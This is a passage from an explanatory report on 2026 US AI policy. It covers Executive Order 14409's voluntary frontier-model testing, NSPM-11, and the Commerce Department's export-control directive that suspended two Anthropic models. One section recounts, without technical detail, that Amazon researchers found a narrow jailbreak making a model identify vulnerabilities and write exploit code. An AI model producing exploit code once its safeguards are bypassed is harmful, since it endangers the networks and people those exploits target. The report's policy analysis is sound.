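The centre's leadership had been unstable since the spring. In April 2026 the administration pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, after four days as director. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic equity to take the job. Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Post, reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also been the centre's acting director.

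The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Anthropic promised ten times the centre's annual budget in free usage credits to the partners testing Mythos Preview. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. AI companies might prefer a tester that cannot forbid anything, but they also benefit when a competent outsider finds a dangerous flaw before their customers do.

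The Associated Press reported in November that a White House office was informally supervising the centre. It relied on two former government officials who knew of the continuing conversations and asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The AP did not name the office, and the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

Several offices would fit. Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, reportedly helped to order the June halt. OSTP is the only White House office on the centre's official list of partners. The new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, reports to Trump and his Chief of Staff, Susie Wiles. None of this establishes which office it was, and Cairncross's reported role in the June halt is not enough reason to assume it was his.

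Critics worry that officials close to the President could alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that decisions that affect the public this much should be explained publicly. Others think working closer to the President could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money.

The critics are right about the danger, but they may overstate how independent the centre was. It belongs to a department whose Secretary answers to the President, and the White House had reportedly intervened in its leadership and publications before anyone reported the new arrangement. The informality is also a problem, because if a finding disappears, Congress will not know whether to question the acting director, Lutnick or somebody in the White House. The last may be the hardest to get an answer from.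 Companies that hand over models without safeguards may also want to know who else sees the results.

The hopeful reading has some logic. A $10 million unit several levels below a Cabinet secretary would otherwise struggle to get the President's attention, and a White House office could make other agencies take the centre's test results seriously. But nobody has reported a larger budget or a permanent director since the change, and the White House could gain influence over the centre without making it more influential. The centre's formal position has not improved either. In the part of Executive Order 14409 on frontier models, NIST is only one of the agencies that others must consult.

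## Who leads, who is consulted and who decides under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Under section 3, which deals with frontier models, three agencies design a classified test and a voluntary framework. The Director of the NSA determines which models are covered, but nobody has the job of deciding whether a company may release a model.

### Section 3, clause by clause

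The opening clause puts the Secretaries of the Treasury, Defense (which the order calls War) and Homeland Security in charge of the design. The Secretary of Defense must act through the Director of the NSA, and the Secretary of Homeland Security through the Director of CISA, so those agencies do the work while their departments remain responsible for it. The three secretaries had 60 days, until 1 August.

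The three must consult the White House Chief of Staff (through the National Cyber Director), the APST, and the Secretary of Commerce (through the Director of NIST). They must also work "in coordination with other agencies, as appropriate", so they can choose which other agencies to involve.

Clause (a) requires the lead agencies to develop and maintain a classified process for measuring a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The next sentence, as printed in the Federal Register, assigns "such a determination" to the Director of the NSA, who must first consult the National Cyber Director, the APST, the Director of CISA and, as appropriate, other representatives of the Defense Department. Commerce, Treasury and the Chief of Staff are not on this shorter list.

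"Such a determination" is ambiguous. Grammatically, it refers to the threshold, because that is the only thing the previous sentence tells anyone to determine. On this reading, the Director of the NSA sets the threshold, but no particular official has to apply it to each model. The law firm Ropes & Gray reads the clause more broadly and describes the NSA as a gatekeeper that identifies the covered models. The broader reading is probably right in practice, since other agencies would struggle to apply a classified test without the NSA. But another agency could cite the narrow reading if it disagreed with the NSA about a model close to the threshold.

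Under clause (b), the framework should let developers ask the government whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with it to select the trusted partners that get the model early. The government's access comes with conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.

The 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", not to the public. Some press accounts, including Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026), are unclear on this point. Suppose a company wants to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October. The government could have it from 1 September, and the company could release it to everyone on 2 October, because the order sets no minimum interval between partner access and general release. The order also says "up to" 30 days, so a developer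 that offered the government three days would still be within the text.

The table shows who does what under section 3.

| Office | Designs test and framework | Consulted on design | Determines coverage | Consulted on coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treasury | Yes | – | – | – |
| NSA, for the Defense Department | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| CISA, for Homeland Security | Yes | – | – | Yes |
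| White House Chief of Staff | – | Yes, through the National Cyber Director | – | – |
| National Cyber Director | – | Yes, as the Chief of Staff's channel | – | Yes |
| APST | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Commerce, through NIST | – | Yes | – | – |
| Other Defense Department representatives | – | – | – | As appropriate |

The table omits two bodies that readers might expect, OSTP and CAISI. The order requires the NSA to consult Kratsios as APST, although Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) lists the OSTP director among those it must consult. CAISI has testing agreements with the companies and can contribute through NIST, but the order gives it no task of its own.

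The Chief of Staff's presence is more surprising. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* takes it as a sign that the administration put political expertise ahead of technical expertise in key areas. This worry is reasonable for the framework's design but weaker for coverage decisions, because the NSA Director has no duty to consult the Chief of Staff on them. The Chief of Staff could still easily pass on her views through the National Cyber Director.

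### What consultation and coordination mean

The phrases "in consultation with" and "in coordination with" have no single legal definition that applies across the executive branch. Officials usually understand consultation as a duty to ask for another office's view and consider it before acting. Coordination usually implies that offices work more closely, sharing drafts and trying to settle their differences before anyone acts.

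The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed three days after the order, directs a committee and the budget director to issue a policy "in coordination with" the APST and "in consultation with" the heads of intelligence bodies. The drafters evidently distinguished between the two phrases, and presumably meant the APST to be more closely involved.

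Neither phrase requires the offices to agree. Executive Order 14409 does not use "with the concurrence of", the wording drafters commonly use to give an office a veto. If the APST thinks the NSA has set the threshold too low, the Director of the NSA has to hear his objection but can then keep the threshold where it is.

Three agencies share the lead on the design work, and the order names no chair. If Treasury wants a short, simple test and CISA wants a longer one, neither can overrule the other, so they would have to compromise or take the dispute to the White House. The Chief of Staff, whom they are only supposed to consult, could well have more influence there than either of them.

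The order lets the NSA Director decide coverage without any other agency's agreement. But he reports to the Secretary of Defense, who reports to the President, and either could press him to reconsider.

Under section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States. If the NSA failed to consult an office, that office would have to complain inside the government. A company could not use the order to overturn a designation on the ground that the NSA had not consulted the APST. Section 5 also preserves each department's existing legal authority, so Commerce keeps its power to restrict exports, although it has no role in determining coverage.

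### The missing decision about release

The order does not tell any official to approve, delay or clear a release, and section 3(c) rules out using the section to create a mandatory licence. The omission seems deliberate. On 20 May, the day before Trump was due to sign an earlier version, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*, a Daily Signal article, that the order would postpone deciding what to do if testers judged a model dangerous. She relied on unnamed sources, but the signed text matches their account.

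Suppose that 20 days into a review, the NSA's testers find that a model can break into hospital networks with little human help. The order does not require anyone to tell the company to wait, and the company would not have to obey if someone did. It can give the model to its partners as planned when the 30 days are over. An official who wants more time has to persuade the company or find authority in another law.

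The order also leaves several smaller matters unassigned. Developers give access to "the Federal Government", but the order does not specify which agency receives it or who else may use the model. It has no criteria for choosing trusted partners, as the law-firm analysis on Mondaq points out, and no rule for when the company and the government want different partners. The Congressional Research Service adds that the order does not make clear which organisations should do technical work, such as building the benchmark, or with what resources.

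The threshold is secret, which adds to the uncertainty. Ropes & Gray warn that developers may not know in advance whether a model is covered, and that the public will not be able to comment on the criteria, as it usually can when the government sets standards. Developers have to approach the government under clause (b) to find out whether the framework concerns them. The agencies finalised the framework in August and may have filled some of these gaps, but they have not published it.

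### The May draft

Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May with technology executives present, but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* contains the full text of a leaked draft. Axios (2026) also published the draft, which makes a forgery unlikely.

The draft is very close to the order Trump signed twelve days later. In both, the framework is voluntary, the same three agencies lead the design, and the clause against licensing has the same wording. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two texts and found two notable differences, both in section 3.

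The length of the government's access fell from up to 90 days to up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR. Leading labs were by then releasing frontier models so quickly that a lab that used the full 90 days for one model might have had its successor ready before any partner received the first. According to an industry source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), it was also unclear whether a company that shared a model with the US government for 90 days could let allied governments run their own safety tests during that time.

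The second difference is that the signed text adds the Secretary of Commerce to those consulted. This was a small gain for the department, because the May draft already required the lead agencies to consult the Director of NIST, who works for the Secretary. Commerce is now consulted at Cabinet level, but it still does not lead anything in section 3 and has no say in coverage.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may not have fought very hard for a larger role for his department. WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation* cites two unnamed people who said he had minimal involvement in the order, partly because Commerce already had early access to models. But that access is a poor reason not to worry about who decides which models the order covers, since testing a model under an agreement gives Commerce no vote on whether the NSA treats it as dangerous.

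ONCD's position is also weaker than early reports suggested. Mitchell's sources expected the order to give ONCD 60 days to write the framework, and Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026) described ONCD as one of the offices that would develop the evaluation process. In the leaked draft, the National Cyber Director serves only as a channel for the Chief of Staff on the design and is consulted on coverage. Either the drafters changed the text late or the sources confused running the discussions with leading the work. A White House spokeswoman told Mitchell that ONCD was in constant communication with the labs, which is a different role from writing the framework.

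### Who wanted what

AP's *Trump Calls off Plans to Sign Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* reported that Trump publicly explained the delay by saying he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Most of what is known about his officials' positions comes from anonymous sources.

The best-supported of these accounts is that industry figures helped stop the signing. Axios reported that former AI czar David Sacks, xAI's Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg all spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Semafor, also citing unnamed people, credited the same three with persuading the White House and said they had found allies at the National Economic Council and in the Vice President's office. The signing may also have been stopped because some chief executives could not come and would have sent deputies, a more mundane explanation that Gizmodo relayed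 from Politico.

The industry was divided. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the voluntary system, according to Fortune (2026). They already gave the government access to their models, so a voluntary framework added relatively little to what they were already doing.

The officials were divided as well:

- Susie Wiles, the Chief of Staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, wanted companies to give the government a first look at new models voluntarily. White House officials described them to TechCentral.ie as a middle camp.
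- The same officials counted Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, and Emil Michael, one of his under secretaries, among the "AI hawks", who feared misuse of the technology and wanted to keep it from China.
- Some officials had favoured tougher drafts. Mitchell's sources described one that would have required early government access, and said some officials wanted to make review a condition of government contracts.
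- The National Economic Council seems to have pulled in two directions. Its director, Kevin Hassett, had floated a licensing system like the one for new medicines, as CSIS recounts. His deputy, Ryan Baasch, pushed with Sacks for the clause against licensing, according to one source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

The Commerce Department and the national security side of the government also disagreed about where the testing should happen, according to a technology industry source cited on 13 May in Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). The evidence for this dispute is thin, but the order leaves little doubt about which side did better.

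Even officials who wanted an order did not always get along. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that Bessent privately complained that a top White House cyber official was moving too slowly. Bessent nevertheless worked with Wiles and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to revive the proposal, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Talks with China on a similar framework had been on hold until the administration agreed on its domestic policy, which gave Bessent another reason to want the order settled.

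WIRED's sources said officials worked through the weekend and met at the White House on Monday 1 June, with Sacks on the telephone. They said Trump approved a 30-day window that night and his aides finished the wording the next morning. Axios separately reported the Monday discussion between Trump, Sacks and White House staff.

The delay in signing coincided with only one substantial concession to industry, the cut in the window from 90 days to 30. Axios' source credited Sacks with that cut, the voluntary framework and the limitation to advanced models, but the leaked draft was already voluntary and limited to covered frontier models. Sacks may have won those two points earlier, against the tougher drafts. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, judged that Sacks had won the delay but lost the larger fight, and a comparison of the leaked draft with the signed order largely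 supports him.

### Treasury and the clearinghouse

Treasury's second task, set out in section 2, was to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days with companies that volunteered to take part. It had to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA first. The clearinghouse deals with software flaws that AI models find and does not handle permission to release the models.

AI models can find software flaws faster than people can repair them. If several companies scan the same program, they may all report the same flaw while nobody scans another program. The clearinghouse is supposed to divide up the scanning, check that the reported flaws are real, decide which to repair first and help distribute the patches.

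CISA and NIST would normally lead such work, and an industry source told Axios that Treasury's expertise in it was unclear. One explanation for Treasury's interest is concern about the banks. In April, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about Mythos. Another explanation, from the Brennan Center, is that the order uses Treasury to make up for a weakened CISA. The administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. Both explanations are plausible, but neither shows that Treasury has the technical staff for the job.

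The order also provides no funds for the clearinghouse, and the Congressional Research Service found that Treasury had not specifically requested any in its fiscal 2027 budget. Companies also have legal reasons to hesitate before joining. Ropes & Gray notes that a court might later require them to hand over vulnerability data they had shared. A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information offers some protection, but according to the analysis on Mondaq, it has repeatedly lapsed and been renewed only temporarily.

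Clause 2(c) directs Homeland Security, through CISA, to help agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Its examples of recipients include rural hospitals and community banks. CISA may therefore want to give a small bank quick access to a model that the NSA considers dangerous enough to cover.

### NSPM-11

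The memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, concerns the government's own use of AI for defence and intelligence. It directs the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff "without delay". These agencies review frontier models but are also eager customers for them, so they have some reason not to hold a model up for long.

The memorandum also requires the NSA to work with the Defense and Energy Departments and the Director of National Intelligence to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect their technology. The partners may share intelligence on threats, attack models together to find weaknesses and help vet the companies' staff. The partnerships are also meant to guard against malicious distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on a better model's answers. They could give the NSA closer contact with the labs than a 30-day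 review, but a company can decline either one.

Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Kratsios, the APST, have a slightly firmer role here than in most of the order. The Defense Department, through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence must send them standard methods for testing national security AI for review before publication, where appropriate. This ensures that they see a draft, which a duty to consult does not, but it does not let them reject one. The methods are for systems that the government uses, not for deciding whether a company may sell a model.

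The memorandum's strongest provision requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts for national security systems with companies that have repeatedly acted against the policies in section 2. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable or materially change an AI system the government depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year but must report it in writing to the APST and the National Security Adviser.

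Crowell & Moring (2026) summarise the trigger as conduct inconsistent with administration policy, but the text is narrower. Refusing a 30-day review would not by itself clearly violate any of the policies in section 2, which mostly concern the systems agencies buy and how they use them. But a company with large defence contracts might not want to rely on that reading, especially after the Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic in March. The Secretary of Commerce is not among the memorandum's fifteen addressees, and the leverage his department used against Anthropic in June came from export-control law.

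## The Commerce Department's power to restrict exports: the order on Anthropic's models

The Commerce Department can order a company to restrict access to an AI model and punish it for disobeying, which neither ONCD nor OSTP can do. This power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department control when American goods, software and technology may go to foreigners. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed the voluntary order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the power to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic then switched both models off for everyone.

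### How export controls bind a company

The U.S. Code (2020) defines an export as shipping or transmitting an item out of the country, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call the second kind a "deemed export". If an engineer at a Texas chip company shows a controlled design to a colleague who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, the law treats the company as having exported the design to India, even though the design never left the building. The rule exists because people can take knowledge home without shipping anything. It does not cover releases to US citizens or permanent residents.

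Most export controls work through published lists, which exporters check to see whether they need a licence for a given item and country. But BIS can also notify a single company by letter that it now needs a licence. This "is informed" letter takes effect immediately and requires no public comment. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

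Section 744.22 of the regulations lets BIS send such a letter if it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end user". This broadly means an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed forces of China, Russia or another listed country. The section covers any item subject to the regulations, so BIS can restrict an item without first adding it to a control list.

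A company that wilfully breaks the rules can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and an individual can go to prison for up to 20 years. BIS can also impose civil penalties without proving intent. The Act caps these at $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can take away a company's right to export as well.

Companies have little recourse in court. The Act exempts export-control decisions from the main provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge an agency's decision as arbitrary. They can still argue that the agency violated the Constitution or exceeded its authority under the statute, but the second argument is hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington required a Chinese textile company to show that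 Commerce had violated a clear and mandatory limit on its power, and found that the company probably could not.

A laboratory would therefore have little chance of persuading a judge that BIS had overestimated the danger of its model. It would have a better chance if it could show that giving people access to the model is not an export.

### Is access to a model an export?

When someone in Toronto sends a question to a model on an American server, they get back text, and the weights stay on the server. The case for calling this an export would be much stronger if the company sent the weights to Canada, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run their own copy. The Biden administration put some model weights on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped that rule in May. A control on weights alone would mainly restrict the company's own foreign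 employees and would not affect ordinary customers.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that ordinary access to a model is not an export, because the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. When BIS revised its rules in 2016, it explained that merely potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treated remote use of cloud software as outside the controls if no technology or source code was transferred. BIS still had these opinions on its website when it restricted Anthropic's models.

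The House of Representatives also seems to have thought that BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled technology. The vote is only moderate evidence of that view, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle doubt about an existing power.

Commerce has some reasonable counterarguments. In the statute, "export" *includes* the two kinds of transaction described above, so other kinds may count as well. Part 734 of the regulations also disclaims any attempt to define the full extent of the government's legal authority. But Lutnick relied partly on section 744.22, which is itself a regulation. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, export *means* the listed transactions, and an agency normally has to follow its own rules until it changes them.

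Another argument is that a foreign laboratory can use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities from its answers, without seeing its weights. Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories do this. The Harvard Law Review essay replies with an analogy to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The analogy fits foreigners in the United States well but those abroad less well, because sending object code out of the country is an export.

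Commerce could also base its restrictions on the model's answers. The regulations define technology broadly, and Rozenshtein suggests that instructions for a cyberattack might qualify if they are necessary to develop or use another controlled item. Commerce would then not have to show that the user received the model, because the user clearly received the answer. But this argument only supports controlling dangerous answers, such as working exploits. To justify cutting off all foreign access, Commerce would have to show that the company's safeguards could not reliably stop those answers.

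BIS also requires authorisation for releasing technology or software through "access information", such as a password. Giving a foreigner the key to an encrypted file of weights could fall under this rule. A chatbot login is different because it does not unlock a copy of the software.

The regulations exempt published software, and the Harvard Law Review essay suggests that this exemption could free Anthropic from the restrictions. That argument is probably weaker than it looks, because it is hard to claim that a company has published a model its customers never receive.

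The arguments against Commerce seem stronger for ordinary use of the models over the internet, but the question is far from settled. Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, while the Harvard Law Review essay called the legal backing novel and uncertain.

### The release and the directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing.

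According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's staff together spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the release, but the government does not appear to have confirmed this publicly.

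Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the government, and officials had some reason to take it seriously because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by Lutnick. He required the company to get an individual licence before any export of the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. He threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobedience. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists the transactions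 that the requirement covered:

- sending or taking a model out of the United States;
- sending it from one foreign country to another;
- transferring it within a foreign country;
- releasing it to a foreign person in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff.

The requirement had no end date and was to last until BIS changed or withdrew it in another letter.

Lutnick's reason became public on 15 June, when Reuters saw a copy of the letter. He had cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to the Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Section 744.22 requires this kind of risk. But the letter did not detail the evidence, and Anthropic said that by the evening of 12 June it had received only verbal evidence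 of a possible jailbreak.

The rule on military intelligence is also an odd basis for a worldwide restriction. Commerce could argue that a ban limited to China would be easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence officer might use an account in Canada. That is a fair point, but it would apply to almost any online service. Mayer Brown called it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person on these grounds.

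The two sides disagreed about what happened before the letter. David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding. The source close to the company said the administration first contacted Anthropic that same Friday. If that is right, Anthropic had at most a few hours to respond, which makes the refusal somewhat less damning.

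They also disagreed about the danger. Sacks described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model the company tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. If these tests are right, blocking Fable 5 did little to keep this capability from foreign spies.

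However, the company ran these tests itself and had a large commercial interest in the result. Officials might also have worried less about the particular vulnerabilities than that a better jailbreak would unlock the rest of the model's hacking ability, though they published no evidence that one existed. The Defense Department had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, so some people suspected that the directive was another punishment. Allies of the administration denied this.

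### Why a limit on foreigners became a worldwide shutdown

Under Lutnick's letter, Anthropic could still have offered both models to US citizens and permanent residents without a licence. It withdrew them because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

A company can block users by country much more easily than by nationality. It can estimate a user's location from their internet address, but the address does not show whether a person in Chicago is American, Canadian or Chinese. ISACA's *When intelligence becomes a controlled capability* makes the same point about cloud platforms with hundreds of millions of users. Even blocking all foreign internet addresses would not have satisfied the letter, because foreigners inside the United States would still have had access.

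Business customers made the problem worse because many of them build a model into their own software. For example, if a nurse on a work visa asks a question in an Ohio hospital's scheduling tool that uses Fable 5, Anthropic sees a request from the hospital and knows nothing about the nurse. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned customers that such indirect use could also count as a deemed export, so they might have to check their employees as well.

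The directive also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein had warned that even a control on the weights alone could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

With more time, Anthropic could perhaps have checked passports, as banks do, and reopened the service to Americans. It could also have applied for licences. But the directive took effect immediately, and the company faced severe penalties for every mistake. The restriction on foreign access therefore amounted to a ban on release for Fable 5, which Anthropic had offered to a vast number of users. Mythos 5 had only a few users, who would have been easier to check, and this presumably helps explain why it came back first.

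The shutdown also hurt people the government wanted to protect. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the restrictions. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blamed the shutdown on the lack of a trusted evaluation process and proportionate remedies. An official whose only options are a warning and an export ban may well choose the ban, even for a flaw an engineer could fix in two weeks.

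Commerce had a more orderly but slower option. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could set technical parameters for worrying models and publish them in a temporary category of its control list, so that all developers would know which models need a licence. This would be fairer than a private letter to one company, but it would not settle whether access to a model is an export.

### Which agencies took part

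The directive was formally Commerce's decision. Lutnick signed it, BIS administered it, and Chris Fall, then the head of CAISI, held technical meetings in Washington afterwards. Other parts of the government were also involved. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, although he does not oversee AI testing. Cairncross also held technical meetings. Unnamed sources told Axios that Cairncross thought Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not shown enough urgency.

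The NSA's role is less clear. In *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the trade journalist Baran (2026) attributes some of the concerns to NSA reviewers but does not explain what they had tested. The classified process that Executive Order 14409 had called for did not yet exist.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave Congress the fullest public account in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied basing the decision on a phone call and said it rested on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's role. But Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts can be true, because strong safeguards may still have a serious gap, or CAISI may have reached its view after 12 June. Commerce has not published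 the assessment that would show whether they are.

Kessler also said that the directive had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy Departments normally help review export licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal agreement to send an "is informed" letter. Commerce could therefore act alone against a model, although it is only consulted on the design of the voluntary framework.

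His answer works better for section 744.22 than for the other provision Lutnick cited. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, including through a letter to one company. But several agencies are supposed to have identified these technologies together, through a process that includes public comment. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. If Commerce had skipped the required process, a court might have rejected this basis for the directive and left the department to rely on the military-intelligence rule.

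### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick let some organisations use Mythos 5 again. He removed the licence requirement for those named in an annex to his letter, for their foreign employees and for Anthropic's. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. Anthropic described the approved group as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

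The less protected model therefore returned first. This makes sense if the government cared mostly about who the users were, since it could check a list of organisations but not the general public. The list also gave Lutnick a good deal of influence over Anthropic's choice of customers, and he reserved the right to change it at any time.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. Anthropic made Fable 5 available again worldwide on 1 July, first on its own services and then through cloud providers.

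By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, working closely with the government. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

According to Baran's account of the 30 June letter, the other conditions Anthropic had agreed to were to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious use of the two models, and to work with the government on how it would release current and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

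Anthropic's commitments on future models went well beyond the jailbreak. It promised to give government partners expanded early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also offered staff and computing power for government testing. These commitments were voluntary, but Anthropic made them to a department that had just shown it could shut down the company's best products. Anthropic described them as partly a continuation of earlier work, and it may have been willing to do most of them anyway.

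Anthropic continued to coordinate with the government on expanding access to Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended. It could presumably have admitted more partners without asking, but caution was sensible because Lutnick could still restore the controls.

To make future disputes less arbitrary, Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Anthropic's proposal has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone can discover it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. Commerce could still act if there were an agreed scale, but officials might have to explain why they thought a low-scoring jailbreak was dangerous.

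### The lawsuit and the questions in Congress

Anthropic complied with the directive and negotiated, but a customer, Legion LegalTech, went to court. The legal technology company had built its platform around Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. On 23 June it asked the federal district court in Washington to strike down the directive (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws. It also argued that the model was informational material, which a separate statute on economic sanctions protects from government restrictions.

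Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. No court therefore decided whether access to a model is an export. A dispute over a future directive could also end without a ruling, because a company that needs its product back quickly has good reason to settle.

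Congress did not get a clear answer to the legal question either. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), a letter of 18 June, two Republican and two Democratic House members asked Lutnick for the evidence behind the directive. They also asked whether Commerce had tested comparable models by the same standard, and whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first.

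In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process set in statute. It objected that Commerce had acted without such a process.

At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in Trump's June order. Kessler was presenting export controls as a reason to take part in a voluntary framework, but no court had approved the legal theory behind those controls.

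## How agencies come to disagree over an approval: the release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's two models were offline in June 2026, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6, which was roughly as strong. ONCD and OSTP reportedly asked the company to limit the release, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly warned it to get more agencies to agree. OpenAI gave the model to about 20 organisations on 26 June and to the public on 9 July.

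Most of the trouble in between looks like poor coordination. There is little evidence that any two agencies disagreed about whether GPT-5.6 was safe enough to release, although the administration did have internal conflicts that summer, especially between National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

### What officials knew beforehand

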